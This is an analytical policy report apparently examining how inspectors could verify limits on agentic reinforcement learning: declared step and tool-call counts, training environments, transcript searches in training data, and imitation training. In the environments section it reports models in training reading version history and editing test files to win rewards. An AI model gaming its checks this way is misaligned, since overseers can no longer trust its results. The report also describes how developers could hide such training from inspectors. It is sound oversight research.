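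A regulator can't rely on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to set a limit either. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 128,000 tokens, and more than 20% of the test cases in its search evaluation exceeded it. When DeepSeek let the model continue beyond the window by managing the context, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. Kimi K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 74.9% when it discarded its history each time it reached a set length. A token count that restarted at each discard would miss the part of the task that raised the score. Windows are also growing, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with a million-token window.

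Counting steps works better, as long as the count includes sub-agents. In the BrowseComp test, Moonshot allowed Kimi K2.5's main agent only 15 steps but gave each sub-agent up to 100. During training, Moonshot keeps the sub-agents' weights fixed and treats their outputs as observations from the environment. A developer using the same design and limits could truthfully declare that the model in training never took more than 15 steps. The third candidate avoids this problem because it counts every agent's calls.

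DeepSeek lists 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science among its agent tasks because the model solves them by running code. Many people would call a model trained on such problems a tool rather than an agent. A count of tool calls can't distinguish it from an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, so the developer would also have to declare what the model's tools can do. Of the four candidates, the limit on tool calls across all agents still seems the best starting point, with the reward horizon as a second figure.

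### Why an average is not enough

The invented developer could hide its fourth stage by reporting averages. Suppose each attempt in that stage makes 60 tool calls. If the developer reports its two reinforcement learning stages together, the 35.2 million attempts average about 12,700 tokens and 5.5 tool calls each. That looks modest, given that DeepSeek-V3.2 averages 16,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, without using any tools.

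The median is worse. It is zero, as is the 90th percentile, because 91% of the attempts make no tool calls. Only a higher percentile, such as the 95th, would show the 60 calls, and the developer could reduce that to zero too by adding more single-turn problems. Yet the agentic attempts account for 71% of the tokens.

Real rollouts also vary in length and number of tool calls within a single stage. *WAR* cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median. In *LOGIGEN*, a small share of rollouts contains far more tool calls than the rest.

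For a ban, the most useful figures are the number of rollouts above the legal limit and their share of all tokens. The developer should also declare the highest cap that its software enforced at any time. A cap is easier to check than a distribution because it is a setting in the code. It can be far above the typical value, but a developer that wants to show compliance can set it at the legal limit.

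The words "at any time" matter because caps can change during training. Moonshot describes a method that alternates between a tight token budget and the normal maximum. The tight budget is set at a percentile of the lengths of correct answers, but Moonshot doesn't publish which percentile. A developer that used this method could accurately quote the tight budget despite having trained without it half the time.

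### Proposals for declaring these quantities

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that providers declare an inference budget, the maximum amount of reasoning a deployed model can do in one call. Auditors would check it against the provider's logs and signed interface specifications. The proposal could become a technical annex to the EU's code of practice. For models with public weights, whose developers don't control the servers, it relies instead on a statement in the model's documentation.

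An inference budget applies to the use of a model and does not show how the developer trained it. It also applies to a single call, and Caparelli Piochi points out that one agentic task can take hundreds of calls. With a budget of 30,000 tokens per call, an agent that made 200 calls could generate 6 million tokens while staying within the declared limit. A budget for the whole task would be more informative.

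The argument behind the proposal, that the same weights can do more when the provider lets them run for longer, is also an objection to relying on training limits. A developer could train a model on 20-call tasks and sell it for 200-call tasks. Some evidence suggests this would work less well than training on long tasks. Moonshot found that models trained under rigid token budgets often fail to use larger ones, but this finding concerns reasoning length and may not carry over to tool calls.

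Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done. One of their examples is the amount of reinforcement learning in post-training. The developer might also prove that a run met a requirement without revealing the exact figures, which would suit a limit on rollout length.

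The amount of reinforcement learning would still not show whether it was agentic. Tools usually run on ordinary processors, so a record from the AI chips might include the tokens but not the tool calls. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a scheme limited to certain data centres can't rule out training on chips elsewhere.

Caparelli Piochi reports no trial, and Aarne and Petrie describe the secure processor only as a proposed technology. For now, an inspector would have to rely on the figures developers choose to publish, in whatever units they prefer.

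## Training environments as evidence

An environment determines many of the quantities that a developer could declare. An inspector can read and run its code instead of relying on the developer's summary. Doing so gives good evidence of what a model could have practised there, but weaker evidence that the developer trained a model there, since companies use the same environments to test finished models.

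### The parts of a software-repair task

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) describes training a coding model on 2,699 repair tasks and illustrates the format with one example, an issue in the open-source project sepal_ui. For each attempt, the training software starts a new container with an operating system, the project's code and the libraries it needs. The model reads the issue, edits files and runs commands. When it finishes, the software copies in tests that the model hasn't seen. The reward is 1 if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and no other test has stopped passing, and 0 otherwise.

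| Part | In this task | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The issue report | The kind of work, and whether a single reply could complete it |
| Starting state | A container image with the code as it was before the fix | What the model could read and change |
| Tools | None in the task folder; the harness supplies them | What the model could do |
| Step limit | Only a time limit of 50 minutes; the run's settings limit turns and tokens | How long an attempt could last |
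| Scoring program | Hidden tests and a script that runs them at the end | What earned the reward, and how late it came |
| Reset | A new container for every attempt | Where one rollout ends, and whether files carry over |

The tools and the number of turns matter most for a rule on agentic reinforcement learning, but the task folder contains neither. Both depend on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Du and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same tasks with three harnesses. With OpenHands SDK, the average attempt grew from 46.6 turns and 43,500 tokens to 83.1 turns and 90,900 tokens during training. With Claude Code, attempts started at a similar length but reached only 51,000 tokens.

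The limit on tool calls may be in yet another file. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide to a widely used training library, sets it in the training script, and its example limit is 25 rounds. So an inspector needs the harness and the training script as well as the task folder.

An inspector who relies on the folder can also be wrong about what the model saw. In *SWE-Next* (2026), each task's record includes the tests that the fix should make pass, but the model receives only the problem statement.

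An environment can change even when its folder does not. The sepal_ui folder identifies its container image by a name ending in "latest", and whoever controls the image store can put a different image under that name. An inspector should therefore record a cryptographic fingerprint of the image.

### What running the environment adds

An inspector can start with two simple checks. The reference solution should pass every test, as Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* explains, and an attempt that changes nothing should fail. Du and colleagues found that the scoring program applied the reference fix itself in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected. Such code looks like a test of the model's work, but the reward doesn't depend on what the model did.

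Other faults appear only when a model attempts the task. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues caught models reading the project's version history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and editing the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. The version history may already contain the fix, and a model that finds it there can finish in a few steps. A task that looks like a long repair may therefore reward a quick search in practice. Counting the turns in real attempts is more reliable than estimating them from the task text.

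The turn count is meaningful only if the inspector's setup matches the developer's. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software couldn't parse the model's tool calls. An inspector whose software had the same problem would classify a multi-step environment as single-turn.

### Where environments come from

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI companies for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of the prices below come from those interviews.

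| Source | Price or scale | Records outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | Staff time | Few, apart from job advertisements |
| Specialist vendors | Usually $200 to $2,000 per task; about $20,000 for a copy of a website, up to about $300,000 for a product like Slack | Contracts, invoices, and probably the vendor's own copy |
| Open hubs and datasets | Often free | The public copy, and perhaps download records |
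| Automatic generation | Tens of thousands of tasks from public code | The public code; nothing if the code is private |

In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 vendors of RL environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They estimate that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites to train its ChatGPT agent, and that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that larger data companies such as Surge and Mercor have also entered the market.

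Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing VC has a stake in the market, since it helped fund the vendor Bespoke Labs, according to Mayfield, another investor in that company.

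Public sources of training environments are the easiest to check. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) releases ready-built ones intended for training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) lists the three public datasets its containers are based on, so an inspector could download the same tasks and compare them with the developer's copies.

Developers can also generate tasks automatically. The system in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) takes a project as it stood before a fix, installs its dependencies, runs its tests and saves the result as a container image. Kourabi and Patel describe a similar pipeline that narrowed 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 usable tasks, and they expect that the large AI companies do much the same.

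What an auditor could find depends heavily on where the tasks came from. If the invented developer had bought the 200,000 tasks for its hidden stage at the usual prices, it would have paid between $40 million and $400 million, which would be hard to miss in its accounts. If it had generated them from code, it might have no invoices, although at the yield of that pipeline it would have needed about 4.2 million code changes. Barber and Denain also heard that AI companies are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and this also keeps the evidence inside the company.

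Running the environments can leave records with a cloud service. Harbor's *RL*, the documentation of the open framework behind the sepal_ui task format, recommends renting cloud containers for large numbers of attempts. Under Du and colleagues' published settings, each training run had about 64,500 attempts. At the 15-minute average they measured with OpenHands SDK, each run would take roughly 16,500 hours of container time. A developer that rented this much would appear in the cloud service's billing records.

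The absence of containers, however, does little to rule out agentic reinforcement learning. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents without containers, using about 5% of the usual disk space. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces much of the environment with language models, one to predict the results of the agent's actions and another to assign the reward. An inspector who searched only for container images would miss both methods.

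### Testing or training?

If an inspector finds the sepal_ui task on a developer's servers, the developer could plausibly claim to use it only for testing. The open framework rLLM runs the same agent code for evaluation and training, and Fireworks AI's *Agentic RL*, the guide to a commercial training service, includes the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 among its supported task sets. A developer could also collect successful attempts at the task for supervised fine-tuning.

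A record that a company bought environments doesn't prove that it used them for reinforcement learning on a particular model. The company probably bought them for training rather than benchmarking, since one vendor's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But when they asked a founder how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning as opposed to producing examples for models to imitate, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer". The purchase date doesn't identify the model either, because companies reuse environments for later models.

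Task selection is a better clue. A model learns only from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so Du and colleagues had a model attempt each candidate task four times and kept only those it solved one to three times. It never solved 72.7% of the candidates and solved 13.4% every time. Benchmark designers have good reason to keep unsolved tasks, since these leave room for better models, so a collection limited to tasks that one model sometimes solves was probably meant for training.

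Evidence that scored attempts fed a weight update establishes that a run used reinforcement learning. Computing the policy gradient requires the exact tokens the model generated, their probabilities and the reward. An ordinary transcript may not be enough, because harnesses shorten and rewrite the conversation as they go. Hugging Face's integration doesn't support agents that run inside the container with their own model, because they leave only a transcript, without tokens or probabilities. Du and colleagues get around this by recording the tokens and probabilities at the server that runs the model. An inspector who found nothing in the harness would therefore have to check the server too.

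These records alone don't prove training, because a developer might keep them to study a model's behaviour. The inspector also needs a record showing that the training program took in a particular batch of attempts with their rewards and produced new weights. That record must show how the program used the rewards, because fine-tuning on successful attempts also uses them, but only to choose examples. When customers train through a cloud provider, some of this evidence exists outside the developer. AWS's *Model evaluation* describes separate identifiers for a multi-turn training job and an evaluation run.

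### A theorem prover trained as an agent

Even clear proof that a developer used agentic reinforcement learning may not show that the resulting system is the kind the proposed rules are meant to stop. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They call the training "agentic", and it fits the definition. The model tries to prove intermediate results one at a time, submits each attempt to Lean, reads the errors and tries again. It can also search a library of known theorems and run Python programs. The reward is 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise.

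Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, whereas Du and colleagues' coding attempts grew longer. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 28 calls in testing. If training used the same cap, that cap would exceed a legal limit of 20 tool calls, but a developer that declared only the average would appear to comply.

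The trained model looks like a tool for proving theorems. As part of a larger system, it helped solve 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, within nine hours. But Chen and colleagues tested it only on theorem proving, so their results can't show whether training also made it better at other tasks, such as running a long software project.

Related work gives mixed evidence on whether trained skills transfer to other tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that they are correct. A model trained in one proof language improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on problems in another, with a checking program it had never used. The skill transferred, though to a closely related task. Ma and colleagues also raised a model's success rate at fixing real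 software issues from 59.6% to 72.5%, but they trained it on that task too, so this gain is little evidence of transfer.

Some evidence also suggests that such skills stay narrow. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities than other tasks do. Du and colleagues found that another company's coding model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the model it was built from when both used Claude Code, but 0.4 points lower when both used OpenHands SDK. If some gains disappear when the harness changes, proof training may not produce a general agent.

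### Rules about the method and rules about breadth

A rule against the training method would forbid training Seed-Prover as well as training a general office assistant. The main argument for such a rule is that there is too little evidence on transfer to show which narrow training is safe. The rule is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can establish a violation by finding one qualifying environment and proof of a weight update from it.

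A rule about breadth would instead limit the range of environments in which a developer may train a model. This is closer to *Keep the Future Human*, which considers generality as well as autonomy. A theorem prover may be highly capable without being general, and users don't have to trust its judgement because Lean checks its proofs. Banning it would give up a useful tool for little obvious gain in safety.

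The breadth of training environments is hard to measure. Du and colleagues' 2,699 tasks might count as one environment because they share a set of tools, but those tools include a command line, which can run almost any program. A developer could also train several narrow specialists and combine their outputs in one model, as DeepSeek did. To show a violation, the inspector would need a nearly complete list of environments, because leaving out the office tasks could make a general agent look like a mathematics tool.

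Banning the method but exempting particular environments seems better. To get an exemption for a theorem prover, the developer would submit the environment, and an inspector would run it to confirm that the model could reach only Lean, the theorem library and an isolated copy of Python. The developer would also have to test the model on unrelated multi-step tasks before and after training to show whether the training transfers to them. Seed-Prover's published results lack this evidence.

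## Searching training data for agent transcripts

An inspector with access to a developer's training data can search it for trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' attempts at tasks. A trajectory in a standard format is easy to recognise. Showing that a large dataset contains none is much harder, because a small number may be enough to train an agent and a developer can rewrite them as ordinary prose. Finding a trajectory also doesn't prove that the developer used agentic reinforcement learning, since the developer may only have trained the model to imitate it.

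### A trajectory as text

The trajectory of an agent fixing a bug in a calendar program, for example, opens with instructions that list the available tools and their arguments, followed by the user's request. The model then writes a sentence of reasoning and calls a tool, such as `bash` with the command `pytest test_dates.py`. The tool's output comes next, perhaps "1 failed, 12 passed". Calls and results alternate until the model writes a closing message. A short marker before each stretch of text identifies its author as the user, the model or a tool.

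*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converted 13 datasets to a common format. Each trajectory has an identifier, an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and a field for details such as the source. An action can be a call to a named function, a piece of code or a message.

| Part | How it appears | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Function names with their arguments | Software documentation |
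| Role markers | A label before each stretch of text | Ordinary chat data |
| Calls | A function name with values, or a command | Source code and tutorials |
| Observations | Command output, errors, web page code | Build logs and crawled pages |

The pairing of calls with results is more distinctive than any of these parts. To remove faulty examples, *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a check that every tool call in its fine-tuning data has a matching observation and a unique identifier. An inspector could use the same test to find trajectories.

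Training files may also record which tokens the model learned to predict. *TrajLong* (2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as an average penalty over the tokens that count:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{m_1 s_1 + m_2 s_2 + \dots + m_L s_L}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_L}, \qquad s_t = -\log q_t$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token given the earlier ones. The penalty $s_t$ is larger when that probability is lower. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. In masked training, the developer sets $m_t$ to 0 for instructions, requests and tool results, and to 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and replies. A mask that is 0 for all command output suggests that the developer knew the text was an agent's work. Unmasked training sets every $m_t$ to 1, so it leaves no such pattern.

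### Where trajectories enter training

Pre-training data usually contains almost no agent interactions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026). To collect more of this data, *Hephaestus* (2025) describes searching web crawls for text similar in meaning to known trajectories and tool documentation.

Developers add many more trajectories in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model continues to predict the next token on selected, often very long documents. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 39.4 billion tokens of trajectories for mid-training, with about 30 million tool calls. With some repetition, these made up 10% of a 500-billion-token run. In a smaller experiment, leaving them out lowered the finished model's scores on three agent benchmarks by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. *MidTool*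 (2026) lists other developers that have reported agentic mid-training, including those of GLM and Tongyi DeepResearch.

If the invented developer had run NVIDIA's stage and counted it as pre-training, the trajectories would make up about 0.5% of its declared 10 trillion tokens. An inspector who searched only the fine-tuning examples would miss all of the trajectories.

Trajectories are most concentrated in fine-tuning sets. Singhal and colleagues used a set of about 430,000, most of them generated by GLM-5.2, another company's model. A developer may also store rollouts with their rewards, but a reward stored with a trajectory doesn't show that the developer's own model generated the trajectory. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, describes recording reasoning, function calls and rewards from two other companies' models, which served as teachers.

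### Open collections

Anyone can download large collections of trajectories. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes one, CoderForge-Preview. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathers sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on chat histories that the SpecStory tool saves in code repositories.

| Collection | Size | Contents and format |
|---|---|---|
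| ADP Dataset V1 | 1.3 million trajectories | 13 older datasets in the common format of Song and colleagues |
| CoderForge-Preview | 258,000 trajectories, of which 103,000 failed | Attempts at 51,000 software issues with the OpenHands harness |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions, 2 million tool calls | Logs of several commercial coding agents |
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions | Markdown text files from 1,441 public repositories |

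These collections contain less long agentic work than their totals suggest. About 1.05 million of the trajectories in the ADP Dataset come from one source that averages 1.3 rounds of interaction, and another 100,000 come from one that averages 1.0. Only about 9% come from sources with a higher average. In an early snapshot of NVIDIA's trajectories, 17% have one model turn and about a third have more than 20 turns. An inspector applying a limit of 20 tool calls would have to count the calls in each trajectory.

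The inspector also needs to know which release of a dataset the developer used. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses a release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions, about a third of the number given in the collection's description.

### Ways to search

Format matching looks for role markers, tool names and the syntax of calls. A short list of tool names can find most calls in ordinary data, since four names account for 65% of all calls in NVIDIA's snapshot. Covering every format takes much more work. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 45 parsers to read logs from 43 agent harnesses. They left out logs that their parsers couldn't read, so their low error rate doesn't apply to unfamiliar formats.

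An inspector can also search for copies of the open collections. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scan of an entire training corpus for text from 208 benchmarks. The scan looks for shared sequences of eight consecutive words or tokens and records the file and line of each match, but it can't find paraphrased or translated items.

A classifier learns to recognise a kind of document from labelled examples. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to label web pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or question-and-answer forum. They then trained a model with only 140 million parameters to reproduce the labels and ran it on 200 billion tokens. An inspector could train a similar model with a category for agent transcripts. Wettig and colleagues also grouped pages by similarity of meaning, and the groups followed topic much more closely than format.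 A search like the one in *Hephaestus* may therefore return many articles about programming along with the transcripts.

Classifiers can handle very large corpora. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes labelling 23.6 billion web documents with a model of about 500 million parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reduces the computation needed by sending only documents that match a keyword search to a classifier. In a search for hazardous biology in one part of the training data, the keywords flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier narrowed this to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. For agent transcripts, the keywords could be tool names and role markers.

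A large language model can also grade examples directly, which is slower but relies less on exact wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used such a model to find training examples that pose the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. They checked its judgements against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand.

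Tracing provenance means following each example back to its origin. The identifiers in *ZGCM-1* link examples to their source records and to decisions about their quality. Such records could show which model produced a trajectory and in which environment, but they depend on the developer's honesty and care. In NVIDIA's snapshot, 25,866 trajectories (3% of the total) have their harness labelled "unknown". Public summaries that follow the EU's template need only describe sources in general terms, so they wouldn't fill such gaps.

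| Method | What the researchers tested | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format parsers | Recognising actions in logs already known to come from agents | Median of 0.4% of actions per agent setup; 65% for one | Not stated |
| Standard text matching | Removing reworded benchmark problems | At least 93% for every single method | Not stated |
| Grading by a language model | Recognising the same reworded problems | Up to 4% of close equivalents; 16.5% and 30.4% of looser matches on two benchmarks | At most 5.5% |

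There seems to be no published study that measures how well any method finds agent transcripts in training data, and none that gives an error rate for provenance records. The figures for reworded problems are the closest available evidence, and they suggest that text matching alone would miss trajectories that a developer had disguised.

### How many examples to read

Suppose the invented developer has hidden trajectories among its 1 million fine-tuning examples, and an inspector reads examples drawn at random. If a share $p$ of the set consists of trajectories, each draw misses them with probability $1-p$. All $n$ draws miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

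$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If the detector recognises only a fraction $d$ of the trajectories it sees, $pd$ replaces $p$.

| Hidden trajectories | Draws with a perfect detector | Draws if the detector misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,300 |
| 78 | About 38,400 | About 54,900 |

The second row matters because researchers have trained an agent on only about 78 examples. The figures in the last column also depend on the detector missing examples at random. If the developer has rewritten all 78 in a form the detector can't recognise, reading more examples won't help.

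A program could scan all million examples instead, but false alarms would then be the main problem. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent examples would flag about 1,000 of them. If the data also contained 1,000 real trajectories and the detector found them all, half of the flags would be correct, but with only 78 real trajectories, just 7% would be. Checking 1,000 flags by hand at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, which is manageable for an inspection team.

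The developer's pre-training corpus, however, has 10 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens, and the same detector would wrongly flag 10 million of them. *DEMUN* (2026) reports a similar problem with false positives in a search for sheet music in scanned library pages. The program flagged about 100,000 of 4 million images, but only about 1,500 of those contained music.

An inspector who wants to avoid missing anything may have to accept even more false alarms. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword list to find stories and discussion about misaligned AI. The list was meant to catch all 230 known examples while flagging less than 10% of the training data. That target would allow almost 100,000 flags in a set of a million fine-tuning examples.

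### Innocent transcripts

Even a correct match may have an innocent explanation. The SpecStory files are in public repositories, where anyone collecting code could pick them up. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes how GitHub shows the complete logs of its cloud agents on public repositories by default. Singhal and colleagues include build logs in their mix as a separate source, and these look like tool results without the tool calls.

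Anthropic reported an accident of this kind in the system card for Claude Opus 4. About 150,000 transcripts that accompanied one of its research papers had ended up in the model's pre-training data. They recorded a model's responses in a fictional scenario, in a format similar to the one Anthropic uses later in training. Anthropic discovered the problem when an early version of the model repeated details from the scenario. Anthropic now adds machine-readable strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training data.

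Formatting can help show whether agent transcripts were included deliberately. Singhal and colleagues put their trajectories into the chat format of their own models and mask the tool results, while the rest of their mid-training data has no chat format. A public log picked up by a web crawl would probably still be in its original form. A thousand logs in the developer's own format, with the tool results masked, would be hard to explain as an accident.

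### Disguise and missing data

Developers also have ordinary reasons to change the format. *WebWorld* (2026) describes converting web trajectories into several representations, including plain-language descriptions, so that the model doesn't depend on any one of them. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) merges the output of two harnesses into one format, which can remove the features that a parser written for either harness relies on.

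A developer that wanted to hide the calendar agent's trajectory could go further and write, "I ran the date tests, saw that one had failed and corrected the time zone." The sentence still contains actions and an observation, but no marker, call or command output. A language model might recognise this as a trajectory, but it would also have to reject the many blog posts in which programmers describe their own work.

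Disguising agent transcripts as prose probably makes the trained model a worse agent. *ZGCM-1* reports that an agent performs substantially worse when the format of its training data differs from the format it later uses. A model that learned only from prose might therefore need some examples with real tool calls. The developer could keep these few, and the inspector would again have to search for something like 78 in a million.

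None of these methods can find data that the developer doesn't hand over. The invented developer's fourth stage generated 3.2 million rollouts during reinforcement learning, but none of them has to appear among the million fine-tuning examples. Even a perfect search of those examples, supplied complete and unaltered, could miss them all. An inspector would need a different kind of evidence to prove that the data they see is the data the developer used. The inspector could ask for the rollouts, but the developer may have deleted them after each update, and none of the disclosure laws in the EU or the United States clearly requires it to keep them.

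## Experiments that produce agents without reinforcement learning

A developer can train a capable agent without generating any rollouts of its own by fine-tuning its model to imitate successful trajectories collected from another company's agent. A ban on only agentic reinforcement learning would not cover this method. However, the published experiments don't show that capable agents can be produced without any agentic reinforcement learning, because the agents they imitate were probably trained with it.

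### Three experiments

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) planted bugs in 128 open-source Python projects and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them, in at most 75 steps per attempt. Of 17,906 attempts, 36% passed the tests. The paper kept only successful attempts, at most three per bug, and fine-tuned a much weaker model on the resulting 5,016 trajectories. Each attempt had a $2 spending limit, so all the attempts together cost at most about $36,000.

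*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, a model with public weights. It found that the models learned more from trajectories of at least five turns, so developers have good reason to prefer long ones. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 trajectories, averaging 42,400 tokens each, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with four doctoral students on programming and research tasks.

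| Experiment | Starting model | Trajectories | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, 32 billion parameters | 5,016 | SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | Average of seven agent tests | 22.8% | 44.8% |
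| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5, 355 billion parameters | 78 | AgencyBench (10 long tasks) | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 78 | AgencyBench | 17.0% | 34.3% |

Raoof and colleagues also list two models that started from Qwen3-32B and were trained by reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 examples each. They averaged 26.9% and 26.7% on the seven tests, far below the imitation-trained model. The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because the amounts of data differ so much, but it shows that imitation can produce the stronger agent.

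Convenience is another reason to choose imitation. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes training on 8,209 successful trajectories and leaves reinforcement learning for later because every attempt would need scoring in its own software environment. Imitation can also start before fine-tuning. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) adds agentic data at that stage and reports 39.9% on the English BrowseComp for a 30-billion-parameter model. That score was measured after fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier stage.

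### What the starting models and teachers had already learned

In the LIMI experiment, Xiao and colleagues used 78 examples to improve GLM-4.5, an agent that reinforcement learning had already helped to produce. The result is therefore less alarming for an inspector than it looks, even though 78 examples are easy to hide. The developer's report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on web searches and software repairs, with rewards for correct final answers and passing tests. It also says this training improved performance on other tasks, including general tool use. The developer's next report, *GLM-5* (2026), confirms that GLM-4.5's agents learned from rewards for outcomes.

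Their other results suggest that the improvement was fairly narrow. The average of their scores on seven other benchmarks, with tools available, rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. AgencyBench has just ten tasks, in the same two fields as the training examples. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their queries with a five-part request to build the board game Gomoku, and one of the ten test tasks is very similar. If that request was also among the 78 training examples, part of the gain could come from training on a very similar task.

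Xiao and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5 on three larger datasets. With 10,000 coding trajectories it scored 47.8% on AgencyBench, but with 7,610 web trajectories it fell to 36.7%, and with 260 others to 29.2%. The choice of examples clearly mattered more than their number. (The paper calls its lead over the 10,000-example model "53.7 percentage points", but this is a relative figure. The difference is 25.7 points.)

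Qwen3-32B has a similar problem. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage in which the model carried out complete multi-turn interactions with tools and received real feedback. Raoof and colleagues therefore can't show what imitation does for a model with no agentic training.

The SWE-smith experiment is the cleanest of the three because Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, whatever its earlier training, could fix only about 7% of the issues beforehand. Imitation therefore accounts for most of its final score. Yang and colleagues also reached 28.2% with only 500 trajectories. If the hypothetical developer hid 500 trajectories among its million fine-tuning examples, an inspector would need to read about 6,000 randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of finding one. For a weak starting model, 6,000 seems a better number to plan around than the 38,400 needed to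 find one of 78.

The teachers are a confound in all three experiments because they may have been trained with agentic reinforcement learning themselves. GLM-4.7 belongs to the same series as GLM-4.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI very likely used some agentic reinforcement learning to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. None of the experiments relied on human demonstrations alone. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, notes that collecting expert trajectories by hand is laborious and expensive.

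If every country banned agentic reinforcement learning, developers might eventually run short of better teachers, but they could still copy today's agents and the trajectories already in open collections. Restricting access to the best agents might not help much. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and the strongest on their tests, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the weakest student.

### When filtering is reinforcement learning

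In these experiments the student imitates another model. A developer can also have a model attempt tasks, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the same model on them. This can be mathematically the same as reinforcement learning, although it sounds like imitation.

Suppose the model attempts $M$ tasks $N$ times each. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developer subtracts no baseline. Every failed attempt then has a factor of zero in the policy gradient and drops out. If $S$ is the set of successful attempts, the estimate becomes

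$$\nabla_{\theta}J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the same successes minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

To reduce this loss, the training program moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which is $MN$ times the policy gradient estimate. Dividing the learning rate by $MN$ cancels that constant, so the two methods make the same update. For a multi-step attempt, $\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$ becomes a sum over the model's actions. *Agent Q* (2024) writes the fine-tuning loss for an agent in this form.

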